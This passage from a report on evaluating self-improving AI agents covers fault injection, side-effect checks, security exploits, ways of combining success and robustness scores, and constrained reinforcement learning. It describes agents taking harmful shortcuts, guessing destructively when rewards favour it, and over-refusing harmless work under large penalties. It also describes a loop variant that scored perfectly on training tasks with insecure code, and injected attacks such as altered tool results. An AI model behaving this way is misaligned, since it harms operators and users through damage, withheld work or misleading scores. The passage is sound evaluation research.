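*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves that one run per variant gives an unbiased estimate of average success, so testing an agent on reworded tasks can take fewer runs than one might expect. More runs of the same variant only reduce the variance. If the variants are drawn independently and 100 runs are available, running 100 variants once each therefore gives a better estimate than running 20 variants five times each. Repeated runs are needed to tell whether a particular wording causes failures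 or the agent was just unlucky.

Someone also has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. If a paraphrase of the cache ticket leaves out the server's name, an agent that asks which server to use will be marked as failing. Flawed tasks distort other measures too. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of airline tasks with the 26 clean ones, almost every agent scored better on predictability and safety on the clean set, because marking a correct answer wrong makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

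Users differ in personality as well as wording. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users personalities ranging from patient to confrontational, and reported that success on one task was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. But the experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks, far too few to tell the effect of personality from chance.

### Injected faults

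Tolerance of tool faults is hard to observe in normal use because tools mostly work, so evaluators make them fail on purpose. A layer between the agent and its tools intercepts some calls at random and returns an error or only part of the data. Engineers at Netflix popularized this practice for ordinary software, where it is called chaos engineering.

Most models in Rabanser and colleagues' tests did nearly as well with a fault probability of 20% as without faults. When Gupta tested some kinds of fault separately, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses requests because it has received too many. With a mixture of faults, they succeeded in 96.25%. Gupta suggests that a variety of faults may help agents adapt, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the results for rate limits and the mixture differ by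 only two runs. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of the 47 faults they met, and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52.

These success rates may look reassuring, but they show only that the agent eventually finished. The most awkward fault is a timeout that arrives after the server has already done the work. The agent sees an error and tries again, and now the customer has two welcome messages. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a simulation around this problem with four kinds of fault:

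- a timeout after the action has gone through;
- a delay before the result becomes visible;
- an action that completes only in part;
- a conflict with a change that someone else has just made.

At the highest fault level, their probabilities were 35%, 25%, 15% and 10%. One agent, running on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, simply retried after an error. Another used the same model with a wrapper around its tools. After an unclear response, the wrapper waited, then checked whether the intended change had happened. If it had, the wrapper reported success. It retried only if the change was definitely missing, and it attached a key that let the server recognise a repeated request. Both agents faced the same random sequence of faults.

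There were 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and agent. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for plain retrying and the second for the wrapper.

| Task | Fault level | Task success | Runs with duplicated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 92% / 100% | 20% / 0% |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 84% / 100% | 44% / 16% |
| Activate a customer | High | 64% / 100% | 72% / 20% |
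| Record an invoice | Low | 100% / 100% | 32% / 0% |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 96% / 96% | 52% / 16% |
| Record an invoice | High | 96% / 100% | 76% / 20% |

The most striking case is the invoice task at the high fault level, where the plain agent succeeded in 96% of runs and duplicated its actions in 76%, so most of its successes must have included an unwanted repeat. Even in the customer task, which called for exactly one welcome message, the success check passed some runs with duplicates. With the wrapper, the agent succeeded in every run of that task at the high fault level, although 20% of the runs contained a duplicate.

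Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction in duplicates significant in all six settings, but by their own figures it passes the usual 5% threshold in only four. In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried did slightly better than the full wrapper, with about 80% success against 72% and duplicates in 20% of runs against 28%. Each retry is another chance for something to go wrong. The study covers only two simulated tasks and one small model, but its results are a good reason to count repeated actions whenever evaluators inject faults.

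Fault injection needs a simulated copy of each tool, which can take a lot of engineering, although the runs may be cheap (Gupta's whole experiment cost less than $10). It also covers only the faults that someone thought to simulate.

### Side effects and the rule of three

The best check for side effects is usually a program that compares the state of the system before and after a run. It gives the same answer every time, and nothing the agent says can change the result. The program has to compare the complete state and allow only the changes that the task calls for, because a check limited to the goal can miss side effects. In one of Gupta's travel tasks, the check passes if the right flight has a confirmed booking in the right passenger's name. As described, it would also pass an agent that booked a second flight.

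Some harm does not show in the final state, so evaluators need the trace of the run to detect it. For example, an agent might read private data it had no reason to open, or skip an identity check with a customer who happens to be genuine. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check traces from the airline tasks for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and ways around company policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The researchers acknowledge that a model judge has its own reliability problems.

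When the event a check looks for doesn't occur in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends this rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The approximation works for samples larger than about 30.

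If an agent does no damage in 60 runs, its true rate of damage could still be as high as 5%. To show that the cache agent deletes a live entry less than once in 200 runs, testers need 600 clean runs. If one of those runs does damage, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/600, and testers would need roughly 950 runs in total, with no further damage, to make the same claim. These limits hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and if the check catches every case of damage. If it catches only half, the limit for n clean runs doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

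### Working exploits

Security needs other tests because an attacker chooses the input. The clearest evidence of a weakness is a working exploit. For the archive tool that Shao and colleagues described, a tester can have the agent unpack a malicious archive on an isolated machine and check for a file outside the target folder. Finding one confirms the weakness without relying on a model to judge the code.

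A failed exploit proves much less, because it may contain a mistake or another attack may work. Attackers can also try again. An exploit that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. This is pass@k from the attacker's side, and it's why a low average success rate for attacks isn't very reassuring. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* also cautions that pass@k describes only the current model and neither predicts nor limits what it will do after more training. Likewise, an agent that resists an exploit today may fall for it after its next update.

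Agarwal and colleagues measure attacks by how much they reduce the chance of completing the task. Their system saves a simulation at several required steps and runs eight continuations from each. It then repeats this with corrupted data, a misleading message, altered tool results or a system failure. At one step, only 37.5% of continuations succeeded even without an attack, so attacks did not cause all of the apparent weakness. The method can show where a long task is fragile, but it has a serious gap as a measure of security because it would count an attack that steals data and leaves the task intact as harmless.

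Exploits probably take the most expert time of all these tests, because someone has to write them, keep them away from real systems and add more whenever the agent gets a new tool. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, so their results don't show whether newer models are more secure.

### Average or worst case

Evaluators must also decide how to combine the results of each test into a score. An average makes sense when the conditions arise by chance and a failure is easy to repair. If one user in fifty writes in a style that confuses the agent, that style should count for about a fiftieth of the score. The worst-case result is more useful when an attacker will look for the weakest point, or when nobody can undo the damage.

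An average can hide severe violations even within a safety score. Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and define the safety score as 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation (0.25) on 20% of tickets, and another commits a severe one (1) on 5%. Both score 0.95, but the operations team would surely prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average for a similar reason, since behaving well 99% of the time does not make up for a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Hsu and colleagues go further and set minimum requirements that an agent must meet whatever its average. They also advise against merging the measures into one score, though a training loop may have to do so.

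A worst-case score is usually too low because it is the lowest of several noisy results. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time under each of ten conditions and is run five times per condition. There is a 95% chance that it will score 60% or less under at least one of them, which will look like a weak spot that doesn't exist. Evaluators should therefore repeat the worst condition with fresh runs before acting on the result. A severe violation still counts even if the fresh runs are clean, because an agent that really did delete a live entry has shown that it can.

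### Variation between whole improvement runs

The tests so far describe an agent at one moment, but two identical copies of a self-improving agent can learn different things and end up with different abilities. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two methods that keep written memories. Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures from successful tasks, while ReasoningBank also saves lessons from failures. Both used GPT-5-mini on three web-browsing benchmarks, WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910) and SCUBA (267). Ye and colleagues ran the whole improvement process three times for each setting and gave the memory writer the true task scores instead of a model's guesses.

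Agents with memory often varied more across three runs than an agent without memory. The spread was larger in 17 of 24 combinations of method and task category. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The largest gap, 10.4 points, was in a category of only 48 tasks. Three runs give a poor estimate of spread in any one category, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the individual figures.

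The order of the tasks mattered even more. WebArena's default order starts with easy tasks, and the agent without memory solved around 75% of the early ones but less than 40% of those after about the 150th. In this order, ReasoningBank raised average success by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate fell 4.5 points below that of the agent without memory. Performance dropped significantly in six of the eight combinations of two methods, two benchmarks and two shuffled orders.

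The stored memories explain some of this. The component that wrote them had no information that the agent could use only a browser, so it kept recommending programming interfaces the agent could not access. In another case, a map website failed to load and the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest line between two points on a globe. The answer sometimes passed the check, so the method went into memory, and the earlier it was stored, the more often the agent used it in later tasks. Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer the grading criteria, the website's error messages and a clearer description of the environment. Under one shuffled order, this raised success from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% the agent achieved without memory.

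Measures such as pass^3 don't apply directly to this setting, because the agent's memory, and so the agent itself, differs from run to run when it reaches a given task. The natural unit of measurement is the whole improvement run. Somebody who deploys such an agent usually gets only one run, which is a reason to care about the worst run as well as the average. But whole runs take a lot of compute. If three out of three improve the agent, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 runs, all successful, or nearly 49,000 tasks on WebArena alone.

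## Combining success and robustness into one score

An improvement loop that measures both task success and robustness still has to choose between agents, so it needs a rule for ranking them. Suppose that self-improvement has produced three versions of the cache agent. Testers ran each version on many tickets and recorded the share of runs that completed the ticket (S) and the share that met the robustness requirement (R), which here means leaving every live entry alone:

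- A: S = 0.90, R = 0.50
- B: S = 0.72, R = 0.72
- C: S = 0.60, R = 0.95

Choosing between two agents is easy when one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, apply a test of this kind to agent runs. They record a run's costs (computing resources, money and risk) separately from its usefulness, and they call a run misaligned if another run within the same budget would have been at least as useful at lower cost, or more useful at no higher cost. Such a test needs no weights, but it doesn't help with A, B and C, because none of them dominates another. Agents that no other agent dominates make up the Pareto front, and choosing among them means deciding how much success a gain in robustness is worth.

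The table shows how that decision is made under each of seven rules. The weighted rules use equal weights, and the hard constraint requires robustness of at least 0.70.

| Rule | What it compares | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | wS + (1 − w)R | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.775 | C |
| Product | S × R | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.57 | C |
| Minimum | min(S, R) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.60 | B |
| Hard constraint | S, if R ≥ 0.70 | rejected | 0.72 | 0.60 | B |
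| Strict priority | R first, S only to break ties | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.95 | C |
| Tchebycheff | largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.115 | 0.15 | B |
| Joint success | share of runs that achieve both | 0.40–0.50 | 0.44–0.72 | 0.55–0.60 | B or C |

### What each rule encourages

The weighted sum is the simplest rule, and it favors whichever gain is easiest to make. At equal weights, one more point of success makes up for one lost point of robustness, however low robustness already is. A scores highest if the weight w on success is above 0.6, and C scores highest if it is below. At exactly 0.6, A and C tie at 0.74, while B scores 0.72. B doesn't score highest at any weight, because on a graph of success against robustness it lies just below the straight line from A to C, and an agent below such a line can't have the highest weighted sum.

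That may not matter if the operators can split tickets between agents. If they used A on a random 40% of tickets and C on the rest, they would get the same success rate as B (0.72) and better robustness (0.77). But most improvement loops keep a particular agent and build on it, so the operators may want a balanced agent like B.

The product does more to protect the weaker measure. A point of robustness adds 0.009 to A's product, while a point of success adds only 0.005, and an agent that scores zero on either measure scores zero overall. But a very high score can still make up for a mediocre one, which is why C wins. The minimum prevents this by counting only the lower score, so it rewards C for completing more tickets but not for becoming more robust. It can also be too strict, since it ranks B above an agent with S = 0.71 and R = 1.00. And it makes sense only if the two scales are comparable,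 but completing 72% of difficult tickets might be excellent while resisting 72% of attacks might be terrible.

A hard constraint sets a limit on one measure and maximises the other:

maximise S subject to R ≥ r₀.

Here the rule selects B for any limit above 0.50 and up to 0.72, and C for any higher limit up to 0.95. Above 0.95, none of the three agents qualifies. An agent gets no credit for robustness beyond the limit.

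A loop that picks among finished agents can simply reject those that miss the limit. Training that adjusts a model's weights in small steps also has to know which direction is better, so it often turns the constraint into a penalty whose size changes during training. In the Lagrangian form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives, with μ for the multiplier, the quantity to maximise is

L = E[r − μ(c − d)],

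where r is the reward, c the cost, d the limit on average cost, and E the average over runs. Training changes the agent to raise L. Meanwhile, a second update raises μ when the average cost exceeds d and lowers it when the cost is under d, though never below zero.

In the example, the reward is success, the cost is 1 − R and the limit is 0.30. At μ = 0, A has the highest L, but its cost of 0.50 exceeds the limit, so μ rises. Once μ passes ⅔, C has the highest L. C's cost is only 0.05, so μ falls until A has the highest L again. The process alternates between A and C and never reaches B, because at any fixed μ the Lagrangian is another weighted sum. Over time it would use A for about 56% of the rounds and C for 44%, with average success of 0.77 and average robustness of 0.70. These averages meet the limit, with a higher success rate than B's. But someone who stops the process to deploy an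 agent gets either A, which exceeds the limit, or C, which completes far fewer tickets than B.

Strict priority is the simplest rule to state, and some researchers recommend something like it for self-improving agents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* proposes three laws modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In order of priority, an agent must stay safe and stable through any modification, preserve or improve its task performance, and be able to improve itself. Strict priority is extreme as a way to rank agents, because measured rates rarely tie and success would hardly ever count. An agent with R = 0.96 and S = 0.10 would beat C.

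The survey's laws are milder because they require an agent to maintain safety, not maximise it. But a loop that applied them literally to each change would keep whichever of the three agents it started with. Moving from A to B or C would lower success and break the second law. Moving from C to A or B would lower robustness and break the first, and B could not become A or C either.

The Tchebycheff rule, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, measures how far each agent falls short of the best values seen so far. Write z_S and z_R for the best success and the best robustness that any agent has reached, not necessarily the same agent. An agent's score is

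max{ w(z_S − S), (1 − w)(z_R − R) },

and the lowest score wins. In the example, the best values are 0.90 and 0.95. B falls short by 0.18 on success and 0.23 on robustness, and at equal weights its score is half the larger shortfall, or 0.115. An agent can improve its score only by reducing its largest weighted shortfall, so the pressure always falls on the measure that is furthest behind. Each of the three agents can win under this rule: C if w is below about 0.43, B between 0.43 and 0.71, and A above that. The minimum is a special case, with equal weights and a perfect 1 as the best value on both measures.

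One weakness is that an irrelevant agent can change the result. At w = 0.45, B narrowly beats C. Suppose the search then produces an agent that refuses every ticket and so never deletes anything. Nobody would deploy it, but it raises the best robustness seen from 0.95 to 1.00. This increases B's largest weighted shortfall from 0.127 to 0.154, while C's stays at 0.135, so C wins.

### Joint success

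None of the rules that use separate averages takes account of whether the agent succeeds and stays robust in the same runs. The rate J at which it does both is the joint success, and the averages only set limits on it:

max(0, S + R − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(S, R).

In 100 runs, B leaves 28 tickets unfinished and damages a live entry in 28 runs. If these are the same runs, the other 72 are fine in every way, and J is 0.72. If they are all different runs, 56 go wrong somehow and only 44 remain, so J is 0.44. C's joint success must lie between 0.55 and 0.60, which means that B could be clearly better or clearly worse than C, and no amount of work on the weights will settle it. (If success and robustness were statistically independent, J would equal the product, which is probably the best argument for using the product when nobody recorded the two results together.)

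The limits can also be informative when they are close together. In Mansoor and colleagues' invoice test at the highest fault level, for example, the plain agent succeeded in 96% of runs but duplicated actions in 76%, so its joint success rate was between 20% and 24%.

To measure joint success, evaluators have to check both task success and robustness in every run. This is easy for side effects and injected faults. It is harder for consistency and other properties of a group of runs, but evaluators could count a group as a success only if every run in it succeeds without damage.

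Joint success also has a serious flaw as a reward, because it treats all failures alike. Suppose the cache agent can't tell whether an entry is still in use. If it stops and leaves the ticket open, the run counts as a failure. If it deletes the entry, the run counts as a success when the entry was unused and a failure when it wasn't. Guessing therefore never scores worse than stopping. Without a separate penalty or limit for harm, a score like this will teach the agent to guess even when a wrong guess would do damage.

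### The Harmony Harness experiments

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules to see which works best in a real improvement loop. It uses secure coding, a convenient test case because programs can check both measures. Code counts as functional if it passes its tests and as secure if it withstands a working exploit that the coding agent never sees.

The experiments used two benchmarks. In SecRepoBench, the agent must fill in missing code in a real C or C++ project without leaving a known vulnerability in it. In BaxBench, it must write the whole server side of a web application. Yu and colleagues divided SecRepoBench into three sets of 30 tasks and BaxBench into three sets of 28. The loop used each benchmark's first set for feedback, and they used the other two to test the finished agent on new tasks. The third SecRepoBench set contained only crash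 types absent from the first. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved the tasks and wrote the changes to the harness.

The loop works roughly like this:

1. It begins with a simple harness that can read files, write files and run commands.
2. It spreads several pairs of weights across the trade-off, from mostly functionality to mostly security, and stores the best harness found so far for each pair.
3. For each pair, the model reads the failures of the stored harness, such as compiler errors and crash traces, proposes a cause, and edits the harness's tools, skills or control logic.
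4. The new harness must pass some quick checks, including a model's judgement of whether the edit merely fits the training tasks. The loop then scores it on functionality and security.
5. The new harness replaces a stored one, either for its own weights or for similar ones, if its largest weighted shortfall is smaller. It can replace two at most.
6. At the end, the loop selects the harness with the highest minimum of the two scores.

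Yu and colleagues report joint success as the main result, but they kept the two rates separate in the search because a failure in joint success doesn't show whether the model should fix the function or the security hole.

Harmony Harness also has two components unrelated to the rule. It stores general edits separately from those that suit only one benchmark, and it uses a planner to assemble a new workflow for each task. The next table compares ways of accepting changes on SecRepoBench. All figures are percentages on the 30 tasks that the loop used for feedback.

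| Strategy | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Functionality only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Merge a functionality prompt and a security prompt | 66.7 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Evolve two harnesses separately, then combine them | 60.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Hard constraint | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Sequential (alternate between the two aims) | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
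| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Tchebycheff | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The security-only result shows that average scores can rise while joint success stays the same. Functionality rose by 3.3 points and security by 10, but the share of tasks with both did not change. The security gains evidently came on tasks that the agent failed to solve. With the Tchebycheff rule, every functional solution was also secure, so joint success was as high as the functional rate allowed. Every functional solution was also secure with the weighted sum, but the functional rate, and therefore joint success, was lower.

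Yu and colleagues gave the weighted sum, the sequential method, the hard constraint and the separately evolved harnesses the same two extra components, so the comparison with the Tchebycheff rule is fair in that respect. But the rule's lead of 6.7 points in joint success is only two tasks out of 30. That could easily be chance, since the figures are averages of three runs with no measure of how much the runs differed. Its lead in security is more convincing, at five tasks over the sequential method and six over the weighted sum.

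The other components also mattered more than the rule did. Without them, the Tchebycheff rule reached only 63.3% joint success. Separating general from specific edits raised this to 66.7%, and adding the planner raised it to 76.7%. Together they added four tasks, twice as many as switching from a weighted sum to the Tchebycheff rule did. Yu and colleagues write that their margin doesn't come from the rule alone.

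Functionality and security also tended to rise together in these experiments. When Yu and colleagues ran the Tchebycheff search alone for three generations, the Pareto front never held more than two harnesses, and in the last generation one harness was best on both measures. A weighted sum can miss an agent like B only when the front has another agent on each side of it, so it can always reach both members of a front of two. The classic objection that weighted sums miss balanced agents therefore probably explains little of the result. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that the weighted sum settles too early, because it accepts a loss of security whenever the gain in functionality is even slightly larger.

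Results on new tasks are better evidence than results on training tasks, because a loop can overfit to the tasks that give it feedback. One variant of Harmony Harness scored a perfect 100 on its training tasks with insecure code. On new SecRepoBench tasks, Harmony Harness raised joint success from 50.0% to 86.7% for familiar kinds of crash and from 36.7% to 66.7% for unfamiliar kinds.

Yu and colleagues also worked out how much of the security gain survived the move to unfamiliar tasks. They compared Harmony Harness with a Darwin Gödel Machine whose reward merged functionality and security into one number:

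| System | Benchmark | Gain on training tasks | Gain on unfamiliar tasks | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Harness | SecRepoBench | 36.6 points | 20.0 points | 55% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SecRepoBench | 20.0 points | 0 points | 0% |
| Harmony Harness | BaxBench | 21.4 points | 10.7 points | 50% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | BaxBench | 10.7 points | 3.6 points | 34% |

The gap between 55% and 0% is large, but the two systems differ too much for the comparison to show that the merged reward caused it. The gap is smaller on BaxBench, where the 34% comes from a single extra task. A third system, which rewrites its whole harness at each step, kept only 20% and 25% of its gains even though it received separate feedback on both aims. When it received feedback on functionality alone, its security on unfamiliar tasks fell below the starting level, by about one task on SecRepoBench and two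 on BaxBench.

The largest test used CWEval, a set of 357 short programming tasks in five languages. Yu and colleagues applied the harness evolved on BaxBench without changing it further. Joint success was 87.4%, against 73.1% for the same model answering in one attempt in the Claude Code harness. Some of that gain may come from having more steps to check the work. The functional rate fell from 91.9% to 89.9%, so the two aims did conflict a little here.

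### Safety as a constraint or as an objective

Yu and colleagues treat security as an aim to pursue as far as possible, but a long line of research treats safety as a limit that an agent must respect. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argued that it is often more convenient to specify a reward and a set of constraints than to design one reward that produces all the right behaviour. Their example was a robot arm that learns to assemble a product and must not hurt the people nearby. In the standard framework, each policy π has an expected reward J(π) and an expected cost J_C(π), and the task is to

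maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, also hold that constraints are the best way to capture behaviour that people consider unsafe.

One practical argument for constraints is that weights are hard to choose. In one of Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot spent far too long outside the zone. With a penalty of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. A designer would have had to search for a workable value in between, and probably search again for the next task. A limit is easier to discuss, because an operations team can say how many lost entries per thousand tickets it would tolerate, but few teams could say how many closed tickets a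 lost entry is worth.

The Lagrangian method finds the penalty automatically, but the agent may exceed the limit during training. In the same experiment, a robot trained this way kept roughly to the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th round of training. It then exceeded the limit because the penalty rose too slowly. Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, which recalculates the penalty at every step, kept the robot much closer to the limit throughout. This matters for an agent that improves while in use, because any damage it does while learning is real.

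*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a model trained on their choices supplies the reward. Dai and colleagues asked people to compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one model to predict helpfulness, which became the reward, and another to predict harm, which became the cost. Annotators also agreed with each other more often when the questions were separate, at 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference.

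Dai and colleagues then compared the Lagrangian method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than the Lagrangian method's adjustable penalty, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses to their test prompts that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. Those rounds included new training prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the constraint. The study also covered only single replies from a small model, not agents that act over many steps.

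Dai and colleagues first wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but training can't easily guarantee that, so they used a weaker constraint and limited the average cost. With a limit of zero, 99 responses at −1 and one terrible response at +50 would pass, because their average is −0.49. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit, and sets out to provide one. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the method also takes a lot of compute, because it involves training three models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the main model by applying the trade-off while it generates text.

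The main argument for making safety an objective is that an agent gains nothing from becoming safer once it meets a constraint. Yu and colleagues use this to explain why the hard constraint did poorly in their comparison, raising security only from 56.7% to 60.0%. Extra robustness is valuable because some of it is lost when conditions change. Harmony Harness withstood 93.3% of the exploits on its training tasks but only 66.7% on tasks with unfamiliar crashes. An agent that had just met a minimum of 70% during training could have ended up far below it.

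But this is a better argument against a low limit than against limits in general. A higher limit would have required more security, provided the loop could work towards it from a starting agent that didn't yet comply. If an agent breaks the limit and no ordinary update can fix it, Achiam and colleagues' algorithm temporarily ignores the reward and only reduces the violation. A loop could also tighten its limit as the agent improves. *CSPO* (2026), a method for constrained reinforcement learning, reportedly copes well with increasingly strict limits and returns quickly to the permitted range.

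Noise is a bigger problem for hard limits than for smooth scores. Suppose passing the gate requires robustness of 70% on 30 tasks. An agent whose true rate is 72% would fail about 32% of the time, while one whose true rate is 65% would pass about 36% of the time. A smooth score is just as noisy, but two similar agents usually get similar scores. With a hard limit, a single task can decide whether an agent is accepted, and a loop that tries many changes will accept some bad ones by luck.

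Whether to use a weighted score or a gate probably depends on whether anyone can repair the damage, as with the choice between an average and a worst case. If the damage can be repaired, it seems reasonable to weigh it against finished work and keep rewarding improvement. If it can't, a weighted score is unsuitable, because enough closed tickets will eventually outweigh any loss. A gate can rule out such damage and still reward improvement. It could reject any version of the cache agent that deletes a live entry in testing, then rank the remaining versions by joint success under tool faults and reworded tickets. The gate would also remove the agent's incentive to guess when it isn't sure about an entry.

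None of the strategies in Yu and colleagues' table combined a limit with a score that keeps rewarding robustness above it, so there is no direct evidence of how well this would work. The limit would also require the most testing, since showing that deletions are rare would take hundreds of clean runs for every version the gate considered keeping.

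## Training the model on a combined reward

An improvement loop that edits an agent's harness can use a combined score to choose between finished versions of the agent. Reinforcement learning instead applies the combined score to individual practice runs, and those scores determine how the model's weights change. Designers can use the same rules for combining success and robustness, but the training algorithm rescales the rewards, which can change the rules' effect.

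### From scores to new weights

Most recent designs use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 while training a mathematics model. One round works like this:

1. The current model attempts the same task several times, typically between 4 and 16.
2. An evaluator gives each run i a reward Rᵢ.
3. The algorithm works out how many standard deviations each reward lies above or below the group average. The result is the run's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std.
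4. It adjusts the weights so that the text the model wrote in runs with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and the text from runs with a negative advantage becomes less likely.
5. It limits each adjustment. If ρ is the new probability of a piece of text divided by the old one, further change earns nothing once ρ has moved past a narrow band around 1. Many versions also penalise the model for drifting far from a fixed reference model.

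Suppose the cache agent attempts a ticket eight times and succeeds five times. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. Each successful run gets an advantage of +0.72 and each failed run gets −1.21. If all eight runs had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that ticket.

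In the basic method, every step of a run gets the same advantage, including the poor steps of a good run. *SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) also compares individual steps that use the same tool. Its agent is self-improving, as training changes its weights while it builds up a memory of tools it has written. The agent earns 1 for a correct answer, plus further rewards for a usable plan, a properly registered tool, a tool call that runs, and correct formatting. None of these rewards concerns safety. A wildcard deletion that ran without an error would earn the reward for tool calls, and the system favours tools from its highest-scoring runs when choosing which to store.

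### Rare harm and tempting shortcuts

GRPO can learn from a safety term in the reward only when runs in the same group differ in safety. If 2% of runs cause harm, about 85% of groups of eight (0.98⁸) will contain no harmful run. In those groups the safety term is the same for every run, so it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. A training step that covers 32 tasks would still include about five groups with a harmful run, so the term has some effect. That effect fades as training makes harm rarer. Once only 0.5% of runs cause harm, 96% of groups contain no harmful run.

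The size of the penalty causes a second difficulty. Suppose a careful cache agent closes 60% of its tickets and never does harm. A shortcut would raise success to 80% but delete a live entry in 10% of runs. If each harmful run costs λ, the average rewards are

- 0.6 for the careful agent, and
- 0.8 − 0.1λ for the shortcut.

The penalty deters the shortcut only if λ is above 2, so that each harm subtracts more reward than two successes add. With λ = 1, which might look like a fair balance, the shortcut still earns an average reward of 0.7, compared with 0.6 without it. If the shortcut did harm in only 1% of runs, λ would have to exceed 20. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, rejects fixed penalties because training may still favour high-reward runs that exceed the safety limit.

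A very large penalty can lead to over-refusal, where an agent declines harmless work. Suppose that on harder tickets even a careful agent succeeds 60% of the time and does harm 4% of the time. With λ = 20, its average reward is −0.2, so an agent that refused every ticket would do better, with a reward of 0.

GRPO also limits what a large penalty can achieve, because it divides by the standard deviation. If one run in a group of eight does harm, its advantage can't fall below −2.47 however large the penalty is, and the other seven runs get about +0.35 each. When four of the eight runs take the shortcut, none of the four does harm in about 66% of groups, and in those groups the shortcut looks better than the careful approach. If harm and success are independent, the shortcut comes out roughly level with the careful approach when averaged over all groups, even with an enormous penalty.

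### Scaling each reward separately

One remedy is to compute a separate advantage for each reward and then add the advantages. In the last example, any weight on harm above about 1.6 would then deter the shortcut, because the success term could no longer absorb or dilute the penalty.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed this method in *GDPO* after noticing that summing rewards loses information. Suppose a model makes two attempts and can earn 1 point for each of two qualities. If the first attempt earns nothing, the second gets an advantage of 0.71 when the rewards are summed, whether it earns one point or two. When each reward is scaled separately, the second attempt gets 0.71 for one quality and 1.41 for both. The method then rescales the totals across the whole training batch to keep them in a stable range.

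The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models trained to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five training runs, the model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy when each reward was scaled separately and 30.2% when the rewards were summed before scaling. It used the right format in 80.7% of cases with separate scaling and 76.3% with summed rewards. The gains were smaller for a model twice the size. Without the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format. None of these experiments included a safety reward.

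Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined separate scaling with the Lagrangian method's adjustable penalty. Each cost is 1 if a run breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit is a rate, such as 1% of runs. On a driving benchmark scored from 0 to 1, the results for real scenes were:

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 |
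| Reward of zero for any serious violation | 0.612 |
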